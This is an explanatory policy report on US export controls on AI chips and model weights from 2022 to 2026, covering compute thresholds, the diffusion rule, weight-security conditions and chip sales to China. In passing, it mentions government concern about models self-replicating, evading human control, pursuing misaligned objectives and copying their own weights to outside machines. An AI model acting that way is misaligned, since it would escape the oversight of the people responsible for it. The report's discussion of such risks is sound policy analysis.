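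For an ordinary language model, developers estimate the number of training operations as

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights and D the number of words or parts of words in the training data. The model uses each weight in one multiplication and one addition for each word, and working out the corrections takes about twice as much arithmetic again, which makes six operations. The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion weights, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion words or parts of words. That comes to 3.8 × 10^25 operations, well under half the threshold.

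The cluster threshold corresponds to about 100,000 H100s. At full theoretical speed, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in less than 12 days. A much smaller cluster could train a model with that many operations in a few months, so BIS needed both tests.

### Safety in the language of defense

Under the Defense Production Act, BIS had to explain what all this had to do with supplying the national defense. It made four arguments:

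1. Makers of military equipment will need these models to stay competitive, so the government must know who is developing them.
2. Products that contain the models may behave "in unpredictable or unreliable ways" and cause dangerous accidents, so the government must know how developers have tested them.
3. Hostile actors could disable or manipulate the models, so the government must know how well developers protect them.
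4. Foreign adversaries or non-state actors could use the models to develop weapons, so the government must know what dangerous capabilities developers have found.

The first reason concerns leadership and has a military purpose. The fourth concerns misuse, and is much clearer than any misuse reason in the earlier chip rules. In it, BIS named non-state actors separately from foreign adversaries, tied the danger to what the models can do, and did not mention China.

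The argument about accidents is harder to classify. A system that behaves unpredictably may be acting against its users' intentions, but unpredictable behavior is also an ordinary engineering concern with new technology, such as a new aircraft engine. And BIS wanted the information mainly to decide which models the defense industry could rely on.

BIS came closer to addressing loss of control of AI in two other places. It wanted the results of tests for "self-replication or propagation", meaning whether a model could copy itself to other machines. Its definition of a dual-use foundation model also covered the evasion of "human control or oversight".

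But BIS took both from the executive order, so they are better evidence of thinking at the White House than at BIS. BIS also made little use of them. It explained why biological weapons, cyberattacks and accidents matter to the defense industry, but never why self-replication would. BIS's press release, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), gives only cyberattacks and weapons as examples of dangerous capabilities, and quotes Estevez comparing the proposal to BIS's long history of surveying the defense industry.

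When the President told BIS to address model safety, it did so without apparent difficulty in the proposal, which Kendler signed. Unfamiliar vocabulary therefore does not explain why the chip rules gave no safety reasons, at least by 2024. But BIS still had to connect the safety concerns to the statute, much as it had connected chip factories to nuclear weapons in 2022.

The proposal would have covered American companies that trained models in the United States, which the export rules could not do, but it would only have required them to report information. A developer that found its model could help someone make a dangerous virus would have had to report this if BIS asked, and could then have released the model anyway. *Request for Comment on BIS Rule* (Chaudhry, 2024), a submission for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, asked for the rule to go further, with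 wider reporting on safety practices, a confidential channel for employees and a registry of large collections of chips.

BIS had not finalized the proposal when President Trump revoked the executive order on January 20, 2025. The Defense Production Act still allowed BIS to collect such information, but the revoked order had required it to do so and had been the source of the thresholds and most of the safety language.

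### Three groups of countries

A week before the revocation, BIS had released its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which lawyers and journalists usually call the diffusion rule. It required a license to send the most powerful AI chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions that depended on the destination and the buyer. The law firm Gibson Dunn's analysis, *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), describes the result as three tiers.

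| Tier | Members | Advanced AI chips | Controlled model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and 18 partners, including Germany, Japan, Taiwan and the United Kingdom | Almost unrestricted for companies based in these countries | Almost unrestricted for companies based in these countries |
| 2 | Most other countries, including Israel, Poland and Singapore | Available up to set amounts | Presumption of denial for local companies; Tier 1 companies may keep weights there in secure facilities |
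| 3 | Country Group D:5, including China, and Macau | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |

As in the October 2023 chip rule, the location of a company's headquarters or ultimate parent mattered, as well as the location of its data center.

BIS expressed the amounts for Tier 2 in total processing performance. By the formula for TPP, one H100 scores 989 × 16 = 15,824, which makes the limits easier to picture. The figures come from the text of the amendments, which AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws and policies, reproduces:

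- A buyer could receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a license, or about 1,700 H100s.
- Each country could receive 790 million TPP under ordinary licenses from 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. BIS could double this if the government gave the United States certain assurances.
- A Tier 2 company whose data centers BIS had approved could have about 40,000 H100s in each country at the start of 2025, rising to 320,000 in 2027.
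- An approved Tier 1 company had no fixed limit, but it could place at most 25 percent of its AI computing power outside Tier 1 and at most 7 percent in any one country there. An American company also had to keep at least half in the United States.

According to Gibson Dunn, BIS explained that it set the limits for approved Tier 2 companies about 12 months, or one generation, behind the clusters it expected the most advanced models to need. This closely resembles the "sliding scale" that Sullivan had rejected for China in 2022, but it applied to friendly and neutral countries. The aim of keeping the lead in American and allied hands explains these limits better than the fear that chips would leak to China. That fear can explain inspections and reports, but it does not easily explain why a data center that had passed every inspection should also stay a generation behind.

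The limits alone could not prevent the training of large models. At full theoretical speed, 40,000 H100s perform 10^26 operations in about a month. BIS therefore added a condition that approved data centers get permission before training controlled models outside Tier 1 or renting out computing power for that purpose to companies from outside Tier 1.

### The control on weights

A model's weights are much harder to keep in one country than the chips used to train it. A trillion weights at one byte each take up 1,000 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone who copies them gets a model that took months to train, without needing the training cluster. If BIS wanted to deny China advanced AI, stolen weights were an obvious way around its chip controls.

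BIS added an entry, 4E091, to the Commerce Control List for the weights of certain closed models, meaning models whose developers do not publish the weights. Exporters needed a license to send these weights anywhere, and BIS would presume denial for buyers headquartered outside Tier 1. BIS also claimed authority over weights produced abroad in data centers with controlled chips. As Gibson Dunn pointed out, that claim covered nearly every large closed model in the world, because almost all advanced chips depend on American technology.

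The control initially applied to models trained with 10^26 operations or more. Executive Order 14110 had given this figure as an interim threshold without deriving it, and BIS used it in the September proposal. The law firm Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* also traces the control to that order. BIS wrote in September that the threshold was above "all or virtually all models in use", so whoever chose it seems to have wanted a round number that would cover the next generation of models.

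Regulators use training compute because companies can estimate it before anyone tests the model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that it is also inexpensive to measure and fairly hard to evade, and that more capable models may pose greater risks if people misuse them or if the models "pursue misaligned objectives". The paper came out after the executive order, so it cannot be the source of the number, but it shows how easily people who worry about misuse and people who worry about loss of control can agree on the same threshold. People who want a lead over China can agree on it too. BIS gave a more neutral explanation in the diffusion rule, calling training compute a "reasonable proxy" for a model's performance.

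The threshold is still better evidence of officials' concerns than a chip's TPP, because its only purpose is to identify large AI models. By January 2025 BIS was clearly concerned with what such models could do, whatever it thought of the hardware. The threshold does not show whose use of the models worried BIS most.

### Guarding the weights

The diffusion rule let Tier 1 companies keep controlled weights in Tier 2 if the facility met security conditions, most of which BIS took from existing government standards:

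- For general security, BIS used NIST 800-53, a federal catalog of controls on information systems, and the requirements of FedRAMP High, the strictest ordinary level for cloud services that hold government data.
- For buildings, it cited Defense Department construction criteria, banned windows in the server areas and required round-the-clock guards or an alarm system with a response within 15 minutes.
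- For AI systems, it required the practices in *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, an information sheet from the National Security Agency, together with related goals from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).
- For staff, it required a program against insider threats based on a CISA guide, and it excluded people who had worked for the Chinese government, military or intelligence services from unescorted access.

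BIS added three conditions specifically for model weights, and the amendments cite no standard for these conditions. Operators had to store the weights on devices that no other organization used. They also had to limit how fast information could leave through any interface that gave access to the weights, even indirectly. If data could flow out fast enough to extract the weights within six months, the interface had to be a narrow, well-defined one that the operator had reviewed for this kind of attack.

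The last condition would have covered nearly every commercial service. Extracting 1,000 gigabytes in six months requires a rate of about 63,000 bytes a second. A chatbot that produces 50 words or parts of words a second sends each user roughly 200 bytes a second, so a few hundred simultaneous users would reach that rate. BIS wanted operators to make sure that nobody could use a busy interface to carry out the weights unnoticed; it was not assuming that the chatbot's answers contain them.

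The January conditions all fit the rival-use reason, since a foreign intelligence service is the most capable thief an AI company is likely to face, and the staff rules are mostly about China. Some of them would also make it harder for an AI system to copy its own weights to an outside machine, a familiar scenario among people who worry about loss of control. BIS had asked about self-replication in September, but the conditions do not mention it. They also do not require a company to test whether its model is dangerous, so a company could meet every condition with a very dangerous model if it protected the model well.

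### What the officials said it was for

BIS began its explanation in the diffusion rule with recent advances in AI and then wrote that better models "will enable malicious actors to engage in activities that pose profound risks". It attributed its main list of those activities to the US intelligence community's 2024 threat assessment. On the same day the White House published a fact sheet with a similar list. The reasons in the two documents divide up as follows:

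- Weapons of mass destruction are mainly a misuse reason here. BIS wrote that AI could "lower the barriers to entry for non-experts" and gave the example of a model that supplies instructions and troubleshooting for making chemical or biological weapons. It also cited a Department of Homeland Security report on the danger from "both state and non-state actors".
- "Powerful offensive cyber operations" could be either misuse or rival use. A criminal group and a foreign army might both want the same model, and BIS did not specify which it meant.
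- Mass surveillance is a rival-use reason, because watching a whole population normally takes the powers of a government.
- Military and intelligence applications are also a rival-use reason. BIS included them, but the White House left them out of its summary of the risks.
- American leadership is a leadership reason, and much more prominent in the fact sheet. The White House called it essential "that the world's AI runs on American rails".

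The first item passes the test for misuse better than anything in the earlier export rules, because BIS tied the danger to how capable the models are, and its account of that danger does not depend on China. BIS said more simply in its press release, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), that AI gives ordinary people tools that used to require special skills, and that some of those people are malicious.

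After listing the same dangers in its fact sheet, the White House wrote that "countries of concern actively employ AI" in these ways and want to undermine American leadership in AI. BIS had similarly moved from discussing weapons design to discussing China in October 2023.

In the press release, BIS also quotes four officials, who stress different things. Raimondo wanted to keep the most advanced AI away from "our foreign adversaries". Matthew Borman, then the acting head of BIS's export office, talked about weapons systems and other military activities. Sullivan first described a responsibility "to preserve and extend American AI leadership", then mentioned countries of concern and malicious actors. None of the four gave the example of an amateur with a chatbot, which BIS used in its own account of the rule.

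BIS cited technological leadership more cautiously in the preamble. Near the beginning, it quoted the Export Control Reform Act on maintaining that leadership, but there it concluded only that companies should have time to prepare and comment before they had to comply. The strongest claims about American leadership therefore came from the White House and Sullivan, as in 2022.

### The missing third danger

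In its September proposal, BIS copied all three dangers from the executive order's definition of a dual-use foundation model. The January account of the risks repeats the two about weapons and cyber operations in nearly the same words, but omits the evasion of human control and adds mass surveillance and military applications.

BIS may simply have followed the intelligence assessment it cited, and the purposes listed in the 2018 Act would have encouraged the same choice. In September, by contrast, BIS was working under an order that mentioned loss of control and a statute that let it ask about almost anything relevant to defense. The change is therefore weak evidence of officials' private views.

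In its account of the risks, BIS came closest to the subject when it mentioned "AI agents", systems that can take actions on a computer or in the physical world. It was concerned that agents let unskilled people write code and use scientific tools. It did not suggest that agents might do something their users did not want.

BIS evidently saw a connection between the diffusion rule and AI safety institutions. One of its public pages, *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, lists Raimondo's remarks to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government bodies that study and test AI models, among BIS's public statements about the rule. On the same page, BIS says it limits computing power because of the risks of "unchecked proliferation" of the most advanced models and largest clusters, which could refer to misuse, use by rivals, or both.

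### Why BIS exempted open models

BIS did not restrict open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. An American company could train a model using far more than 10^26 operations and publish its weights without a license, and people in China could then use it. BIS stated at the end of its security conditions that nothing in them prevented "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code".

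The exemption also covered closed models that performed no better than a published one on widely used tests, even if they had taken more than 10^26 operations to train. If someone published a model that took 3 × 10^26 operations to train and outperformed every other open model, the threshold for closed models would rise to about 3 × 10^26, because restricting a weaker model would achieve nothing once everyone could download the stronger one.

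Long-standing export law partly explains the exemption. The EAR generally do not apply to published technology, and BIS used the existing definition of "published" in the new rule. To restrict open models, BIS would have had to change that principle and would probably have faced a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects the publication of information and, according to some courts, computer code.

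The Commerce Department had also studied the question, because the executive order told it to consult the public about open weights. Its telecommunications agency, NTIA, produced the report *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. One chapter, *Societal Risks and Well-Being*, judges open models by "marginal risk", the harm they add beyond what people could already do with other technology. NTIA concluded in July 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions and that the government should keep watching. The best open models were still somewhat weaker than the best closed ones, so one could think the serious dangers were yet to come.

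The exemption for published models is still hard to reconcile with the aim of preventing misuse. A terrorist group can download an open model, remove its safeguards and run it where no company can watch, which makes publication the easiest route to the misuse that BIS described. An official concerned mainly with misuse would have wanted at least some limit on how dangerous a published model could be. BIS could have argued that it lacked the authority to set one, which would mean that export rules were a poor tool for preventing misuse.

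BIS allowed approved data centers to give customers anywhere online access to finished models. It wrote that it would prohibit this only if equivalent restrictions applied to computing power in the United States. Someone with bad intentions and no technical training would probably use such a service. BIS set no requirements for its safeguards, which would have depended on the company that ran the model.

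Concerns about rival use and American leadership also fit the exemption for open models imperfectly, since Chinese developers and the Chinese army can use these models as easily as anyone else. But these concerns explain the rest of the rule much better than misuse does, including the limits by nationality, the share of computing power that American companies had to keep at home, and the protection of closed weights against theft. The concern about misuse was probably sincere, and it explains why BIS thought the most capable models deserved special treatment, but not who was free to have them.

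In its *Response to RFC on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on catastrophic risks from AI, generally supported the framework as a way to reduce those risks. But it asked for changes, including to how the rule defined controlled models in relation to open ones.

### The charge of market control

Nvidia, Oracle and the European Commission all objected to the rule around the time of its release. Ned Finkle, Nvidia's vice president for government affairs, accused the administration of trying to rig the market and said the restrictions would do nothing for American security. Ken Glueck, an executive vice president at Oracle, which rents out computing power, had argued a week earlier that the rule would hand much of the world market to Chinese suppliers. Two members of the Commission objected to US restrictions on some EU countries and said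 the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk.

The European complaint is understandable, since the list of partners included only 10 of the EU's 27 members. Poland and the Baltic states were in the middle tier, even though they belong to NATO and have some of the strongest reasons in Europe to stay close to Washington. Harithas (2025), writing for CSIS, thought they would feel slighted, "and bitterly so". According to Gibson Dunn, BIS sorted countries by whether they had adopted controls on AI chips and computing power like the American ones, not by whether they were allies. This is consistent with a concern about diversion to China, but it is unlikely to have reassured a Polish buyer who wanted chips for a hospital or a bank.

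The administration replied, in the White House fact sheet and officials' statements, that the limits would rarely affect ordinary trade. Orders of up to about 1,700 advanced chips, the "overwhelming majority" of orders, needed no license. The 18 partners faced no restrictions on chip purchases, other governments could double their allocations by making an agreement, and approved companies could buy much more. The White House also said it had spent ten months discussing the rule with industry, Congress and foreign governments. Raimondo said the rule would not stifle innovation or American leadership.

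This answers the claim that the rule would stop most sales, but not the charge that the government wanted to shape the market. Most orders can be small even if most chips go to the few very large data centers that the limits were designed for. The White House did not really deny an interest in the market, since it wanted the world's AI to run on American technology and linked that goal to national security. The security conditions also required an approved data center to prove that it did not depend on advanced chips from Chinese companies, which would have protected sales of American chips as well as the data inside.

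Nvidia's version of the charge is less convincing if it means that BIS was favoring American business as a whole. The rule limited how many chips Nvidia could sell, and it would have made expansion harder for an American cloud company that planned to put most of its new computing power abroad. The companies likely to benefit were large cloud companies that already had enough capacity in the United States to meet the 50 percent requirement.

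Oracle's prediction about Chinese suppliers depended on how soon they could replace American ones. Harithas thought they could not in the short term, because Huawei was still one to two generations behind Nvidia in performance and manufacturing capacity. Oracle's objection was stronger over a longer period, since countries that could not get enough American chips would have had a reason to help Chinese suppliers catch up. The objection was also about American leadership, so the two sides disagreed less about that aim than about whether wide sales or tight limits would better achieve it.

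In May 2025, shortly before exporters had to comply with most of the AI diffusion rule, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

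## The reversal of 2025 and the January 2026 rule on sales to China

### The H20 and the supercomputer reason

The Trump administration first tightened the chip controls on China. On April 9, 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license to export the H20, a slower chip Nvidia had designed to meet the 2023 limits, to China or any other country in Group D:5. As with the A100 in August 2022, the government informed the company directly and published no rule. According to Nvidia's securities filing, the government was concerned that buyers might use the chips in a supercomputer in China or divert them to one.

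The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. BIS had left memory bandwidth, the H20's main strength, out of its 2023 chip limits. Nvidia (2025) reported that it had sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s that quarter before the requirement took effect, and that the requirement led it to take a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and purchase commitments.

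Since 2022 the EAR had required a license for chips that an exporter knew were going into a Chinese supercomputer, so the government's reason again matched an existing legal test. But the H20 is an odd chip to restrict out of concern about traditional supercomputing. By Nvidia's published figures, it performs about 44 trillion operations a second at 32 bits but only 1 trillion at 64 bits, the precision that suits weapons simulation. About 4,500 H20s reach the regulatory limit of 200 petaflops at 32 bits, while reaching 100 petaflops at 64 bits would take 100,000. The permitted volume fits 400 racks, so each would have to hold 250 H20s, several times what an ordinary rack holds.

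The "supercomputer" was therefore very probably an AI cluster. *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, a Reuters story carried by Fidelity, quotes the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that favored the restriction. The institute argued that Tencent, a Chinese internet company, had already installed H20s in a facility for training a large model, and that this very likely breached the supercomputer control.

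### May 2025: the end of the diffusion rule

On May 13, 2025, BIS announced that it would rescind the diffusion rule it had issued in January. It argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. These reasons mostly concern American leadership. BIS did not address its own January warning that powerful models could help amateurs make chemical or biological weapons.

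BIS published three guidance documents the same day, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025). One describes how to prevent chip diversion. Another explains how General Prohibition 10, which forbids people from dealing in items they know are involved in an export violation, applies to advanced Chinese chips.

The third document is the most informative about reasons. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated* (2025), the agency determined that access to advanced chips for training AI models "has the potential to enable" weapons of mass destruction and military-intelligence uses in China and other D:5 countries. It warned that three activities might need a license:

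- exporting chips to a cloud company that will use them to train models for a company with headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau
- transferring chips that a cloud company already has, for the same purpose
- as a US person, providing support or services that may assist such training

In 2022 BIS argued that advanced chips help with the calculations behind nuclear weapons. In this statement, BIS connected chips to weapons through a trained AI model but did not explain what the model would contribute. The statement is also unclear about when a license is required. It first limits the requirement to cases where someone knows that the model will serve a weapons or military-intelligence use, but its three examples mention only knowledge of the training itself. An American company whose customer in Malaysia trained a shopping assistant for a Chinese retailer could not easily have told whether it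 needed a license.

In the May statement, weapons of mass destruction are a rival-use reason, because the danger depends on where the model's owner is headquartered. The January 2025 rule had mentioned people acting without a state's backing, but the May statement does not. BIS's export policy therefore included a clear misuse reason for about four months.

### Kessler's testimony and the AI Action Plan

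Jeffrey Kessler, whom the Senate had confirmed as head of BIS in March 2025, testified to a House subcommittee on June 12. According to Axios (2025), he defended a budget request of $303 million as a matter of national security in the global AI race. According to notes by the newsletter Nimitz Tech (2025), the hearing focused mainly on enforcement, particularly against the diversion of AI chips to adversaries. Kessler also estimated that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. He warned against complacency because China was investing heavily in making more, but the low estimate became important in the argument over the H20.

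The White House published its AI Action Plan on July 23. The plan describes advanced computing as a source of both economic growth and new military capabilities, and says that keeping it from adversaries is a matter of geopolitical competition and national security. This combines the leadership and rival-use reasons, as officials had under Biden. The plan recommends using features in the chips to check which country they are in, working with the intelligence agencies on enforcement, and adding controls on the components of chipmaking machines. Under the plan, the United States could use foreign direct product rules and tariffs to pressure allies that did not adopt similar controls.

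Another part of the plan calls for exporting American chips, models and software as a package to allies and partners, so that they do not turn to Chinese suppliers. The plan thus supports sales to friendly countries and restrictions on hostile ones. It does not propose selling AI chips to China.

Elsewhere, the plan acknowledges that the most powerful models may help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, and that developers poorly understand how their models work. It recommends testing and research in response to these concerns, which are among the main ones in AI safety, but it does not use them to justify the chip controls.

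### Selling chips to keep China dependent

A little over a week before the plan came out, the government had told Nvidia that it would grant licenses for the H20 after all. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on television that he wanted Chinese developers to become addicted to American technology, and that the United States should sell them chips slightly better than they could make. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, argued that the sales would deny Huawei a huge protected home market that it could use to grow and compete abroad.

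Kevin Hassett, President Trump's economic adviser, made the same case on Fox News. Semafor's *Debatable* (2025) quotes him saying that if China does not buy American chips, "then they're innovating and making their own chips". Fortune (2025) reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had complained for years that the export controls would encourage Chinese alternatives and shut American companies out of the market. Nvidia had an obvious financial interest in making this argument.

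According to Shorouk News' *لجنة في الكونجرس تنتقد السماح ببيع رقائق إنفيديا للصين*, Lutnick and other officials also argued that Chinese companies might already be able to get chips as good as the H20 or better. If so, selling H20s would do little harm, but Chinese companies would also have little reason to depend on them. The two arguments are consistent only if the dependence comes from something other than the chip's speed. The most likely source is CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, which many AI developers already use and would have to replace if they moved to Huawei's chips.

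John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, disputed the facts in a letter to Lutnick. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China* reports that he argued the H20 was far better than anything China could produce in volume, especially in memory bandwidth. He also gave an estimate that Huawei's manufacturing partner would make only 200,000 Huawei AI processors in 2025, which matched Kessler's ceiling. Moolenaar wanted a limit that moved with China's own production and stayed just ahead of it. Lutnick had described a very similar standard, so the two men disagreed mainly about how good and how plentiful Chinese chips were.

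A third reason was unrelated to AI. Lutnick said the H20 was part of a trade agreement under which China would resume sales of rare-earth magnets. BIS could not easily have cited this in a preamble as a reason for or against a control, because the 2018 Act does not list negotiating over magnets among its purposes.

### The government's share

In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from licensed sales of Nvidia's H20 and AMD's comparable MI308 chips to China. According to Fortune, Nvidia said publicly that every licensed sale would benefit the American economy.

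A payment to the government does not make a chip less useful to a foreign army. The payment also raised legal problems, because the 2018 Act forbids the government to charge a fee for considering a license application, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. An official who approved a license partly for the money would therefore have had a good reason not to record that motive.

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved customers in China, with 25 percent going to the government. He excluded Nvidia's newest chips, the Blackwell generation and its successor. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, later described closed-door testimony by Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, in The New Republic's *Nvidia's Top Lawyer Confirms Trump Put Our National Security for Sale*. By Meeks's account, Trump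 negotiated the share personally with Huang, and after Teter warned that Nvidia could not lawfully hand over its profits, the administration arranged to collect the money as a tariff. Meeks is a political opponent writing in an openly hostile magazine, but the rule that followed is consistent with his account in one respect.

### The reason in the January 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the H200 decision into the regulations on January 15, 2026. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain exports to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Exporters still need a license, which BIS can refuse.

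BIS gave its reasons in two sentences. It first wrote that US policy recognizes the need to maintain the country's "technological superiority". It then found the change necessary "to ensure the national security benefits of U.S. leadership in artificial intelligence (AI)". It did not explain how selling chips to China produces these benefits, or mention the argument about dependence that Lutnick and Sacks had made in public.

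In the January 2026 preamble, BIS leaves out several reasons it gave in earlier preambles. It does not mention military-civil fusion, which had been its main argument for restricting civilian sales since 2022, or say whether it has changed its mind about that argument. Nor does it discuss China's military modernization, the surveillance of Chinese citizens or any danger from powerful AI models. Military and weapons uses appear only in the conditions that exporters have to meet.

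BIS issued the rule as final, without inviting comments before or afterwards. It claimed an exemption from one of Trump's deregulation orders, saying the rule's main direct benefit was to national security. It expected 100 more license applications a year, because companies are more likely to apply when they have some chance of success.

### Why the H200 qualifies

A chip qualifies for case-by-case review if its TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. BIS gives the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The figures below come from the manufacturers' specifications.

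| Chip | 16-bit operations (trillions a second) | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB a second) | Review for China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 4,800 | Case by case |
| MI325X | 1,307 | 20,912 | 6,000 | Case by case |
| B200 (Nvidia Blackwell) | 2,250 | 36,000 | 8,000 | Presumption of denial |
| MI355X (AMD) | 2,517 | 40,272 | 8,000 | Presumption of denial |

The H200 is well inside both limits. The MI325X's TPP is less than half a percent below the threshold, so BIS almost certainly chose 21,000 to include it. The two newer chips exceed both limits. Nine months earlier, the government had considered the H20 too dangerous to sell without a license, and the H200 has nearly seven times the H20's TPP.

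The limits on TPP and memory bandwidth alone do not exclude every Blackwell chip. A B200 has two dies, and a chip with only one would have a TPP of about 18,000 and a memory bandwidth of 4,000 gigabytes a second, both within the limits. In its summary of the rule, BIS restricts the new policy to chips that were already for sale in the United States on the day of publication, which would exclude such a chip. But the amendments, which are the part of the rule with legal force, do not include this restriction.

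In effect, BIS allowed China to apply for chips about one generation behind the best. This resembles the "sliding scale" that Sullivan rejected in 2022, except that BIS wrote fixed numbers into the regulations and would have to amend them to keep the gap constant.

### The conditions

An applicant must meet nine conditions to get case-by-case review. BIS explains the purpose of some, and the purpose of the others is fairly clear from their content.

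| What the exporter must do | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| Report the chip's specifications, any changes to them, and the number shipped to US customers | Sales of an altered chip; the figures also let BIS check the sales cap |
| Show that the exports will not delay American orders for advanced chips or divert factory capacity from them | Shortages for American buyers |
| Keep sales of the chip to China and Macau, measured in TPP, to 50 percent of sales to US customers | China catching up with or passing the United States in computing power |
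| Confirm that there is no military, military-intelligence, nuclear, missile, chemical or biological use, and no listed party | Direct use by a rival's armed forces or weapons programs |
| Obtain the buyer's procedures for checking its own customers | Barred users renting the chips over the internet |
| List any remote users from China, Macau and six other countries | Users whom BIS does not know about |
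| If the buyer rents out computing power, verify that no undisclosed user will get model weights trained on the chips and no barred party will get remote access to the trained algorithms | Barred users getting the results of training without the chips |
| Describe the buyer's physical security | Theft and diversion |
| Have an independent American laboratory test each shipment, which it can do by sampling | Chips more powerful than the application states |

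The second and third conditions serve the leadership reason. The third limits China to at most a third of the combined American and Chinese sales of a given chip. If US customers have bought a million H200s, for example, Chinese customers can receive 500,000. BIS wrote that it wanted to ensure that the destination's computing capabilities "do not exceed" those of the United States. The cap is generous for that purpose, because it would let an American chip add half as much computing power in China as in the United States. It also does not count the chips that China makes, smuggles or rents abroad. But it leaves out America's newer chips too, so the real gap could be much wider than two to one.

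Most of the other conditions concern rival use. They depend heavily on what Chinese buyers tell the exporter about themselves and their customers. BIS reserved the right to check the information, but in 2022 it had complained that China did not cooperate with inspections, and it did not explain why the buyers' assurances had become more reliable. (BIS addressed remote access outside China in its rule of November 2026.)

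The condition on weights is the only one about AI models. A Chinese cloud company that trained a model on H200s and published the weights would seem to break it, because the weights would reach users not mentioned in the license. The condition is therefore stricter than the diffusion rule, in which BIS expressly protected publication. It restricts who can receive the weights, but BIS did not ask Chinese developers to test their models for dangerous abilities. An official worried about misuse or loss of control would probably have wanted at least that before helping them train larger models.

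The testing condition may also have been meant to raise money. The laboratory must test the chips inside US customs territory, and BIS kept the presumption of denial for qualifying chips that go to China from any other country. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan. Sending the chips through the United States does not make them less dangerous, and a laboratory in Taiwan could measure their speed equally well. The detour makes more sense as a way to collect the 25 percent tariff that Trump imposed on imports of such chips in the same week, which the preamble does not mention.

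### One reason for opposite policies

In 2022, one reason Sullivan and Kendler gave for restricting chips was to keep the American lead as large as possible. In January 2026, BIS gave the same reason, American leadership in AI, for allowing sales of chips more than three times as powerful as the A100.

This alone does not show that either administration was insincere, because the two sides make different predictions. Supporters of restriction think a chip sold to China adds directly to Chinese computing power. Supporters of sales think it also takes a customer away from Huawei, leaving the company with less money and experience to improve its own chips. The main disagreement is over how many Chinese chips each American chip displaces, and how soon.

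In the short run, Nvidia's sales to China would probably displace very few of Huawei's. A congressional committee later disclosed that American companies had applied to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026. Even if Huawei's output had grown to several times Kessler's estimate of 200,000 a year, Chinese demand would have far exceeded it, so Huawei could have sold everything it made with or without Nvidia in the market. The case for sales has to rest on longer-run effects. Chinese developers might keep writing software for Nvidia's chips, and investors might put less money into Chinese alternatives. These effects are much harder to measure, and the Chinese government can offset them with subsidies.

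The same reason could support both policies at once. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told a Senate committee in June 2026 that controls on chipmaking equipment were crucial to keeping America's technological edge, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). This is consistent with selling chips, because a government that wants China to remain a customer has good reason to keep it from buying the machines it could use to become a competitor.

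The leadership reason by itself is therefore almost no evidence of motive. If officials who want to restrict sales and officials who want to allow them would both cite leadership nine times out of ten, finding it in a preamble doesn't help identify which kind of official wrote it. The 2018 Act makes the problem worse, because its paragraph on technological leadership encourages officials to use this language whatever they decide. The leadership reason is also consistent with motives that neither administration would have put in writing, such as revenue, a trade agreement or the interests of a large company.

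The details of a rule are better evidence. The 50 percent cap and the protection of American orders suggest that someone in the government treated keeping the American lead as a practical goal. The route through US customs suggests that someone also wanted to raise revenue.

### The case against the sales

The House Foreign Affairs Committee held a hearing on January 14, the day before the rule took effect. Pottinger (2026), a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, warned in *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* that the H200 would speed up China's military modernization. BIS had given essentially the same reason for its controls in 2022. Finer (2026) was Biden's principal deputy national security adviser while the White House was developing those controls. He told the committee in *Written Statement of Jon Finer* that he had worked on no more important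 issue in government.

Other critics appealed to the same reason as the administration. David Feith, who had worked on technology at the National Security Council, told a Senate committee in June 2026 that export controls were important for preserving America's technological, economic and security advantages (Feith, 2026, *AI and the American Dream*). Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that the United States could "stay ahead in this race" by keeping its AI chips from China, according to an article that Sen. Jim Banks (2026) posted on his website.

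Mast had introduced a bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, to put this view into law. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, it would write the restrictions on the most advanced chips into statute and add safeguards for sales of other chips. The committee passed it 42 to 2 six days after the H200 rule took effect, so members of both parties shared the objection. Banks, a Republican from Indiana, had proposed a separate bill to give American buyers priority over those in China. BIS's condition about American orders addresses the same concern.

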